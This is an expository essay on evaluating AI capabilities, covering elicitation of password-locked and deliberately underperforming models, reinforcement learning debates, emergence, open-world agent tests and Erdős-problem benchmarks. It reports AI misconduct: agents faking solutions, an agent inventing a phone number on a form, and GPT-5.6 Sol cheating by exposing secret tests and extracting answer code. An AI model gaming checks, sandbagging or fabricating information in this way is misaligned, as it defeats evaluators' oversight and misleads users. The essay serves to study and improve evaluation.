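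The bug-explaining task shows that a model's score can plateau below its real ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues switched to demonstrations written by the strong model that the locked one had learned from, the score came very close to the ceiling. The earlier shortfall therefore came from demonstrations the model couldn't imitate well, which an evaluator without the password could not have known. Poor demonstrations also caused shortfalls. Training on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama's own level but often left them far below their real one. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens evaluations in which a developer fine-tunes a new model on an earlier version's answers, as Anthropic did when it tested Claude 3.

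The experimenters also tried to unlock the models without demonstrations. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers, the experimenters fine-tuned it on the best 64, and they repeated this fifty times. This method recovered most of the skill in programming and in explaining bugs. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

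*The Elicitation Game*, published in 2025, added a tougher lock based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen inputs, whereas a password lock only teaches the model to write worse answers. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the real skill of both kinds of locked model, but activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's skill. The paper recommends fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access, and suggests combining techniques. Its results also show that recovery rates depend as much on the lock as on the method, so the finding that fine-tuning recovers hidden skills has been shown only for the locks tried so far.

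### A few parameters, a few bits

Evaluators can also limit the training by changing very few of the model's parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained a few randomly chosen parameters and froze the rest. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the untuned model and the fully fine-tuned one. For example, if full fine-tuning raises a score from 20% to 80%, recovering half the gap means reaching 50%. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions. Fewer might be enough if they were chosen better, so the paper presents its counts as upper bounds on the minimum number needed.

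A hundred parameters at 16 bits each hold 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. That is too little to contain a school subject, so the changed parameters must be steering the model towards something it already has.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this intuition into a measure. If a model gives the right answer a probability p, the answer costs −log₂ p bits to encode: one bit when the model is tossing a coin, and almost none when it is sure. The evaluator records the cost of each training answer just before the model trains on it, and compares it with the cost of an answer to a fresh question once training has ended:

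EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th training answer, L is the average loss per test answer, and EDL (excess description length) measures how many useful bits the model learned from the training data.

Suppose two models start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per answer, and both end at 0.2 bits. The first gets there after two examples, so its EDL is 2 × 0.8, or 1.6 bits. The second improves steadily over a thousand examples, with an average excess of 0.4 bits, so its EDL is about 400 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, and only the first model's faster improvement suggests that it already knew the answers. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports a similar contrast in real models, where eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example are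 enough to bring out a large part of a model's best performance.

### Telling elicitation from teaching

A fine-tuned model that scores well may have already had the skill or may have learned it from the training. The difference matters in practice because anyone with a few examples and a little computing time can bring out a hidden skill, while teaching a new one takes data and money, and its cost is easier to predict. Researchers have proposed several signs for telling the two apart, but each fails in some cases.

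Counting examples is the simplest way to measure how much fine-tuning taught a model, but a single example can carry a lot of new information, as Donoway and colleagues note. If a message uses one of a million possible cipher keys, one pair of plain and coded texts may reveal the key, and the model has then learned about 20 bits it could not have known. Conversely, Greenblatt's multiple-choice models needed hundreds of examples to show a skill they certainly had. Counting bits, as EDL does, accounts for the cipher case. But EDL is an average over the kinds of question in the data, so what a model learns about rare questions barely affects it, however important those questions are.

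The number of changed parameters has no natural threshold either. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, looked for behaviours that a model shows only in unusual circumstances. They trained a random fraction of the parameters and divided the result by the result from training all of them. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a current open model, earlier researchers had found prompts that make it claim to have run code it never ran, but none that make it lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for the invented code runs and zero for the other two behaviours. This difference disappeared when Kane and colleagues trained too few parameters for the model to learn anything, or trained all of them, which taught it every behaviour.

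For the larger models, these are fractions of the parameters in LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. Five per cent of those parameters is still far more than the hundred that were enough in the 2025 study, so a parameter count means little without a comparison. Kane and colleagues therefore always compared the suspect model with a control model, or the suspect behaviour with control behaviours. The test can still miss a hidden behaviour. They had trained one model to leave long tasks half finished when nobody seemed to be checking, and it was as hard to retrain in that habit as the other models were. The models were known to be capable of all the behaviours tested, so it is still unclear whether the method can distinguish a hidden skill from an absent one.

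Transfer to held-out tasks can be stronger evidence of hidden skill, but it isn't conclusive. A model can't learn history from biology questions, so if training on biology raises its history score, the knowledge of history was probably already there. Greenblatt and colleagues saw such transfer between subjects, and even between programming and mathematics when each had its own password. But when they trained a locked model on a kind of problem outside the locked set, it recovered little, so a lack of transfer doesn't prove that a skill is absent. Transfer doesn't prove that the skill was already there either, because teaching a model a general method, such as checking its own work, should also raise its scores on tasks it wasn't trained on.

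Using the signs together helps, and so does a control model known to lack the skill. But a matching control may not exist for the most capable models.

### Does reinforcement learning add skills?

The largest dispute over whether training elicits existing skills or teaches new ones concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind much of the recent progress in reasoning. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training raises the probability of answers like those that passed.

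Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, mostly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which are now old. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original "base" models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes on a set of school problems and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 questions, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones, whereas distillation, which trains a model on a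 stronger model's solutions, does add some.

The replies published in 2026 mostly accept the measurements but dispute the conclusion. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, observe that an average can fall even as some problems become newly solvable, if others stop being solvable. Training usually samples about eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the success rate is probably high enough that 256 attempts would almost certainly include a right answer. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it narrows the range of answers the model gives. In their run, the single-attempt score rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise locates the danger in problems that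 the base model solves only occasionally.

Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and found that some became solvable. This is weak evidence on its own, because a model with a true success rate of 0.3% on a problem fails all 256 attempts about 46% of the time and could solve it in the next round by luck. Their other experiment provides stronger evidence. They trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

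What a model already knows seems to matter a good deal. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that on multi-step tasks, trained models stay ahead of their base models as attempts increase. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation that covers both results. In a small experiment, they trained a network on handwritten digits, some far more common than others, and then applied reinforcement learning. Practice on the rare digits at first let the network solve more problems overall, but with long training it forgot the common digits and the total fell. By this account, forgetting hides the gains in subjects that a model already knows well, such as school mathematics, and hides much less in unfamiliar ones. A network that recognizes digits is very different from a language model, but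 Nguyen and colleagues found a similar trade-off between easy and hard problems in language models too.

Studies of the models' internals haven't settled the matter. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that the training changes the model's output but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that are absent early in training but present at the end. Both findings could be true, since the papers measure different things.

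Part of the disagreement is about words. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that "elicitation" should mean raising the probability of what a model can already reach within a stated budget, and "creation" should mean extending that reach. The name of the training method doesn't settle which has happened. When reinforcement learning holds a model close to its starting point, the ideal result is

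q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where p₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, R(y) is its reward, β sets how strongly the training holds the model back, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If right answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0 and β is 0.1, the odds of a right answer grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A solution that the base model finds once in 10,000 attempts would then appear about 69% of the time. A tester who had made a hundred attempts before the training would probably have seen none, and would think that a new skill had appeared.

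*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* gives an example in which whether training adds a capability or elicits an existing one depends entirely on how many attempts the tester allows. Suppose a problem has five steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time, and in 128 attempts it will most likely fail every one. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the problem about 17% of the time. The paper calls this a new capability. But a tester who allowed a thousand attempts would have had about a 91% chance of seeing the base model succeed, and could fairly call the improvement elicitation. The paper's supporting experiment trained models on single operations in invented systems of algebra, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Success on the chains closely followed the product of the success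 rates on the steps. The models therefore transferred their training to harder problems without anyone showing them a solved example, but the paper and its opponents would still describe this result differently.

Training on demonstrations can also make it hard to tell whether a skill was hidden or newly taught. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) note that reinforcement learning commonly scores each answer against the group's average, so a problem with no successes contributes nothing to training. In each of three rounds, they therefore added a teacher's worked solutions to about twenty problems at the edge of the model's ability. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, whereas training with the worked solutions raised it 9.8 points above the base models. Cai and colleagues describe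 this as moving beyond the base model. But if needing few examples is a sign of hidden skill, some sixty demonstrations would suggest that the model already had it.

The measurements are useful to an evaluator even if that dispute stays unresolved. When a user can make many attempts and check them automatically, the version with the best single-attempt score may not be the one that solves the most problems. A tester who has both the base model and the trained one should run both at a large k. Experiments in 2026 have already exceeded the base model's pass@256 score, a best-case result that Yue and colleagues treat as an upper bound on what such training can deliver.

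### Fine-tuning for the worst case

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain them, so E has to include fine-tuning by strangers. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it fine-tuned the larger of the two to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, the two areas where it was most worried about misuse. The fine-tuned model still fell short of OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. OpenAI said this finding contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

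This is a sensible way to estimate an upper bound, since a developer with expert staff and a lot of computing power will probably get more out of a model than most outsiders could. But the score is only a lower bound on C. Treating it as an upper bound assumes that nobody else will do much better, and that assumption weakens over time because training methods improve, computing gets cheaper, and the developer can't take back published weights.

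### Skills that nobody can demonstrate

Fine-tuning works best with good demonstrations, and nobody can write those for a skill that no person has. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations if a program can check the answers, but the model must sometimes succeed, and this requirement caused difficulty with the locked mathematics model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that training without human labels can match or exceed training with them on a variety of tasks, so the lack of human examples may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Evaluators would still not know when to stop training, because they have no password to unlock the model's full skill and measure its true score.

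Natural gaps between what a model knows and what it shows may also be harder to close than artificial ones. A password lock is a simple rule, and the model was recently trained to give the strong answers it hides. Even fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers, which should teach nothing useful, slightly raised the locked models' scores on two of the four tasks, which suggests that some of these locks are easy to remove. In a toy experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, small networks that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that received it afterwards, though all of them eventually unlocked. A model that deliberately underperformed in tests might be harder still to unlock. Fine-tuning's success on password locks is therefore only modest evidence that an ordinary model lacks a skill when fine-tuning fails to raise its score.

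## Searching for unexpected skills

The methods described so far start from a skill the tester has in mind, such as arithmetic, hacking or explaining bugs. A model may also be good at something nobody thought to test. A capability spike is performance far above what people expected. It can be a jump, which is a large gain from one model to its successor, or a peak, which is a skill at which a model performs far better than it does at related skills.

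Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives examples of a large jump between models and of uneven skills within a single model. Claude Mythos scored 80% on GraphWalks, which fills a model's context window with data and asks it to keep track of many threads at once, when earlier models had scored below 40%. In spring 2026, the best models could match only about 40% of the pieces of some IKEA furniture to the right step in the manual, and GPT-5.5 Pro regularly got one primary-school mathematics question wrong. Yet models of that period had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. This ability looks like a peak because a person who can prove a new theorem can nearly always do school arithmetic, and people expect a model's skills to cluster in the same way.

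*Large Language Models and Emergence*, a 2025 survey, lists the assumptions behind a claim that a model has an unexpected skill, including that the skill is new and general, that the model isn't relying on memorised data or some other shortcut, that simpler models lack the skill, and that nobody could have predicted it from the model's size and training data. The assumption about simpler models is often wrong because poor elicitation can hide a skill they have, as in the comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol across two harnesses.

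### The argument over sudden emergence

The debate about jumps in ability began with models that are long outdated. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of their examples was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. The scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

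Such jumps can also show that an earlier failure was explained too confidently. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. PaLM, a later Google model with the same general design and 540 billion parameters, scored above chance without the changes GPT-3's developers had proposed.

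In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their reasoning that a score which only registers success above a threshold can jump even when the probability of a correct answer rises smoothly. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with probability p. The probability of an exact match is then p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the exact-match rate rises from 0.1% to 2.8%, which looks like no progress on a small test. When p rises another 0.2, to 0.9, the rate reaches 35%.

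Wei and colleagues had already found that cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives the right answer a higher probability, was improving all along on six tasks where small models scored near chance. But they thought scoring could explain the jumps only partly, at best, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model picks one answer instead of having to match a string of tokens.

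*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the scoring explanation on multiple-choice questions. It replaced accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²

Here N is the number of questions, ŷᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j of question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. Suppose a model gives the correct option 10% and the three wrong ones 70%, 10% and 10%. Its Brier score is 1.32. If a later version gives the correct option 40% and the wrong ones 45%, 10% and 5%, the score falls to about 0.58, but accuracy stays at zero because the model still picks a wrong answer.

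The jumps remained under these measures, which suggests that scoring alone didn't produce them. Accuracy, probability and Brier score all stayed flat until the model's pre-training loss (its average error at predicting text during its main training) fell below a certain level, and then all three improved. A continuous measure can show gradual progress, but the progress may still be sudden. Schaeffer and his co-authors had accepted that some discontinuities might be real.

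*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but rises smoothly on a finer one. The answer depends on who is asking. A programmer whose code either runs or crashes sees a jump, even if the underlying probabilities change smoothly. Someone forecasting the next model's abilities would care more about the smooth curve, since it may give a warning while the pass rate is still zero.

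### Forecasting a jump

Recent work has moved from debating whether jumps in capability are real to trying to predict them, mostly in small models. The 2025 study of small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) tracked several continuous measures during training, including word length and vocabulary range, and found that they changed abruptly at the same time. It attributes these changes to the model reorganising internally, since pass-or-fail scoring could not have produced them.

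Chance also affects whether a model learns a skill. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined Pythia, a family of small open models, using ten models of each size whose training started from different random numbers. One task was to continue a repeated run of digits. At the smaller sizes, some models learned to do it and others never did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten learned it, and larger models generally learned it earlier. So when only one model of each size exists, as is likely with frontier models, a skill that seems to appear at a certain size may be missing from the previous model only by chance.

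The most precise forecasts come from *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint. Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and watched for induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Induction depends on a simpler component that looks back at the previous token. When this component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of the training run.

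Howe then tried to make the method fail by using an artificial language in which looking at the previous token is useful in itself. The component formed in ten models that were blocked from acquiring induction, and the simple rule gave a false alarm for all ten. A stricter rule that combined several signs of the mechanism gave no false alarms. The method requires researchers to name the skill and already understand its internal precursor, which they cannot do for an unexpected skill in a frontier model.

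Pre-training loss might be a more general guide. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that if researchers could identify the loss at which a skill such as planning tends to appear, developers could prepare tests before a training run reached it. This is still a hope, and for now evaluators mostly find new skills in large models by giving them hard tasks and watching what happens.

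### Open-world evaluations

Benchmark tasks have to be cheap to run and easy to grade, which excludes many tasks that might reveal an unexpected skill. Kapoor and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluation" for tests with fewer of these restrictions. Typically, an agent gets one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks. It works with live services and real people, humans can help it past incidental obstacles, and the evaluators read its logs closely instead of reducing the result to an average score. No single feature is essential, and Kapoor and colleagues include an experiment in which Claude played Pokémon, although the game was cut off from the outside world.

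Benchmarks don't do this because such runs are expensive. Anthropic spent about $20,000 to have Claude write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Few people could pay for hundreds of runs at that price, or keep someone on call to help with each one.

Human help makes it harder to say what the agent achieved. In one experiment described by Kapoor and colleagues, researchers asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed and faked solutions when working alone, but one of them, Claude Code, succeeded with human guidance. Under the definition of capability, the guide belongs to E, and the success is a lower bound only for someone who can supply similar guidance. Evaluators therefore need to record when, how and why people stepped in.

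### An agent publishes an app

Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX to run open-world evaluations regularly. In the first, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy because they wanted to know whether the agent could handle the paperwork: signing certificates, a privacy policy on a public web page, screenshots, compliance forms and Apple's review.

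The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that can use a browser and work for days. It had its own virtual Mac, with permission to control the screen, and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The team told it that this was an evaluation and that they would count avoidable requests for help, but that it could freely ask for help with obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. They had already fixed bugs in the scaffold using two dry runs, which stopped before submitting anything to Apple. The setup took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees.

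In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later without objections, so the experiment didn't test how the agent would respond to a rejection.

People intervened five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these to Apple's rules or to infrastructure. For example, Apple blocks simulated clicks on its two-factor authentication prompts, a person had to approve the app's release, and OpenClaw crashed once. The researchers acknowledge that treating the crash as an infrastructure fault was a judgement call. The fifth intervention was avoidable. The agent asked for help because it couldn't find login details it had received earlier. After a team member suggested reusing them, it found a stored access key and carried on without logging in.

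The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking the team for one, an error nobody noticed until a later reading of the logs. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instructions contributed, because they had told the agent that avoidable requests would count against it. The finished app worked, but its sound switch did nothing and one of its App Store screenshots had visible formatting errors, so Apple's approval is a fairly crude measure of quality.

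The run cost about $1,000, but development and submission accounted for only about $25. Almost all the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, without being told to, the agent switched to shorter memory files and delegated the checks to subagents, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A pass-or-fail score would not have captured this change.

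A single success proves that this configuration can publish a simple app with some human help, but it is weak evidence of how often it would succeed. After one success in one attempt, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Evaluators also can't rank models from one run each, since two attempts by the same agent might differ more than attempts by two different agents. To estimate reliability, they would have to repeat the run, and Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting pass@k or success per dollar where that is affordable.

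Even the low end of that interval may be bad enough for Apple, because someone who wants to flood the App Store pays for the set-up once and can then submit apps for around $25 each, without caring how many fail. The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing the result. But people who want to use an agent for their own app need to know how reliable it is, which this experiment didn't measure. Similar confusion about what a success meant fuelled public disputes over the AI-built C compiler and a web browser that other agents wrote.

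### Unsolved problems as a test

Mathematics offers tasks that are just as open-ended but much easier to check. During 2026, AI systems solved several problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve, and Quanta Magazine reported that many in the field described a "phase transition" in the models' mathematical skill. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can make major contributions to research, which makes them lower bounds on what AI can do.

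In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call companies' announcements of math problems solved by their models "a numerator without a denominator", because the companies didn't announce the problems they had tried and failed to solve. Following the mathematician Terence Tao, Adamczewski and Bloom add that outsiders often didn't know the cost, how much mathematicians had helped, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

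Their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, fixes the list of problems in advance. Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed hundreds of mathematical problems, and Bloom maintains a website that catalogues them. He chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

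Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. On its own, this result is weak evidence of a jump in ability from Sol to Astra. If the two models were equally good and had solved two problems between them, Astra would have solved both about a quarter of the time.

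Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
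| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time it tried, so luck doesn't explain the two official successes. Epoch AI didn't report repeated attempts by the other four models, so they might also solve these problems occasionally.

Problem 1 shows how much the budget matters. Erdős dated it to 1931 and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra found sets that break any such limit. It did so in the official run, but the result didn't count because it cost $405 and the limit was $300. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that Astra's prices weren't yet public and their software had charged it at about half the real rate. Its unsuccessful attempts really cost $545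 to $572. They applied the limit at the true prices afterwards, though a model that had been shown its real remaining budget might have used it differently.

The failures are harder to interpret. Epoch AI made 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining 63 problems, between two and five on each, and none succeeded. But if Astra could solve a problem one time in three, as it did with problems 548 and 571, three attempts would all fail about 30% of the time. A model may also find a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved a famous Erdős problem about distances between points, its proof was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines of code.

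Later results confirmed that AI could solve more than 3% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, twelve more than Astra had solved in Epoch AI's attempts. Many of the solutions came from a set of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The 17 solutions combine different systems and budgets, so they aren't a score for any one model. Astra's official score is still 3% because it applies only to one attempt per problem at $300.

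### How searching produces false spikes

The more places an evaluator looks for a surprising skill, the more likely they are to find one that isn't there. Suppose a model has no real skill at any of 200 unusual tasks but has a 1% chance of passing each test by luck. The probability that it passes at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The evaluator will probably find at least one "hidden skill", and will find two on average. The same calculation applies to 200 prompts tried on one task, or to 200 people who each try something different and post only their successes. In the last case, perhaps nobody will realise that a search took place.

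Retesting apparent successes with new questions removes most of the false ones. Suppose the model has two of the 200 skills and passes the tests for them 90% of the time. The first round then yields about 1.8 real successes and 2 lucky ones, so a reported success is slightly more likely to be luck than skill. After the retest, about 1.6 real successes and only 0.02 lucky ones remain. The questions have to be new because a model that passed due to a flaw in one question would pass that question again.

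Alternatively, the evaluator can require stronger evidence from the start. With 200 tests, the evaluator can keep the chance of any lucky pass below 5% by limiting each test's lucky-pass rate to at most 0.05/200, or 0.025%. Readers can make this adjustment themselves only if the evaluator reports how many tests, prompts and models were tried, including those abandoned early.

A proof that passes Lean's checks is different, because it is valid even if the model found it by luck. But selection can still badly mislead people about how often to expect a success. The Decoder describes a database of attempts to solve Erdős problems with earlier AI models, in which only 1–2% had succeeded, mostly on easier problems. Tao warned at the time that the failures rarely got published while the successes went viral. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from Astra in August 2026, its researcher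 Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI didn't say how many it had tried and failed to solve.

Contamination, where a model has seen the answers in its training data, produces false spikes that repeated testing doesn't expose, because the model gives the memorised answer every time. New questions help only if they differ enough from the training tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that training tasks can closely resemble even test questions that developers have kept secret. An agent with internet access can also look up published answers during the test, and more of them appear online each year.

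Open problems avoid the simplest form of contamination, because no complete solution existed for a model to learn. Once someone solves a problem, though, later models can learn the solution. When comparing models, Epoch AI therefore leaves out problems solved before a model's training cut-off, the date when its training data ends. At the end of October 2026, no model it had tested had a published cut-off later than June, so none could have learned the new solutions. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a new proof may only recombine known techniques, and mathematicians can need a long time to judge how original it is.

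### Successes that come from cheating

A model can also pass a test by exploiting a weakness in it. METR (2026) encountered this on a large scale in June, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had previously tested in its standard scaffold.

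To calculate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For a strong model, the result depends heavily on a few very long tasks, and therefore on what METR does with the runs in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
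| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of scoring the runs in which Sol used the exploit makes an assumption about what it would have done otherwise. Counting them as failures assumes Sol would never have solved those tasks honestly, though it may have cheated only because that was quicker. Counting them as successes treats finding the answer key as equivalent to doing the work. Excluding them removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks and made the interval so wide that it is almost useless.

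METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend in AI progress and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

Even the lowest of the three estimates, 11.3 hours, may overstate performance without cheating, because METR could count as failures only the cheating it detected. Any exploit it missed counted as a success. Evaluators can sometimes fix the weakness that allowed an exploit and run the task again, as Glazunov and Brand did with their memory-corruption tasks.

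FrontierMath Erdős is designed to make cheating harder. The model works in one sealed environment, and only its proof passes to another, where a checker confirms that the proof establishes exactly the original statement and assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. Tampering with its own copy of Lean therefore wouldn't help the model. Most software tasks have no equivalent check, because a program can pass every test and still not do what the tests were meant to measure.

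## Controlled tests of where models fail

A test score overstates a model's skill if the model cheats, and can understate it if the test is badly built. To find where a model fails, researchers vary one feature of a task at a time and see how the score changes. They can make the task longer or larger, reword it without changing its logic, or change the rules so that a remembered answer becomes wrong.

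### Making one task steadily harder

The tester picks a task whose difficulty depends on a single number, such as the number of digits in a multiplication problem. A program generates new problems at each level and checks the answers. The tester then plots the success rate against the level to find where the model stops being reliable.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues used this design in *Faith and Fate* (2023). GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers got longer. In September 2024 the computer scientist Yuntian Deng reported that OpenAI's o1 could multiply numbers of up to nine digits with decent accuracy, while GPT-4o struggled beyond four. All three models are now outdated.

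A steep drop suggests that the model lacks something it needs for larger problems, but small errors can produce the same curve. If a task takes T steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability

P = pᵀ

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 31-step task 73% of the time, a 255-step task 8% of the time and a 1,023-step task almost never, even though its skill at each step stays the same. To check whether these ordinary slips explain a model's failures, a tester can measure the steps separately and multiply their success rates. If the model does worse on the whole task than that product predicts, the shortfall, called the compositionality gap, suggests that something else is also going wrong.

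The evidence for a limit is stronger if the drop also stays in the same place when the tester changes the prompt, raises the token budget or allows more attempts. Otherwise, the drop may come from answers that were cut off or large problems that have no solution. The model's reasoning setting also matters a lot. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026), a study of chains of equivalences, found that DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning could follow little more than a single link. DeepSeek-R1, an older model that reasons before it answers, kept its error rate below 1%, though the rate rose slowly as the chains got longer.

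### Changing the wording but not the logic

In the second kind of test, the tester takes a question the model can answer and changes details that don't affect how to solve it, such as names, numbers or the order of the options. If the score drops consistently across many variants, the model was probably relying on the original wording, perhaps because it had seen the question in training.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned school arithmetic questions into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Every model did worse when only the numbers changed. The models did much worse when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones.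 Remarks like this lowered accuracy by up to 65%. The drop was 17.5% for o1-preview, which was the strongest model in the study but is now long outdated.

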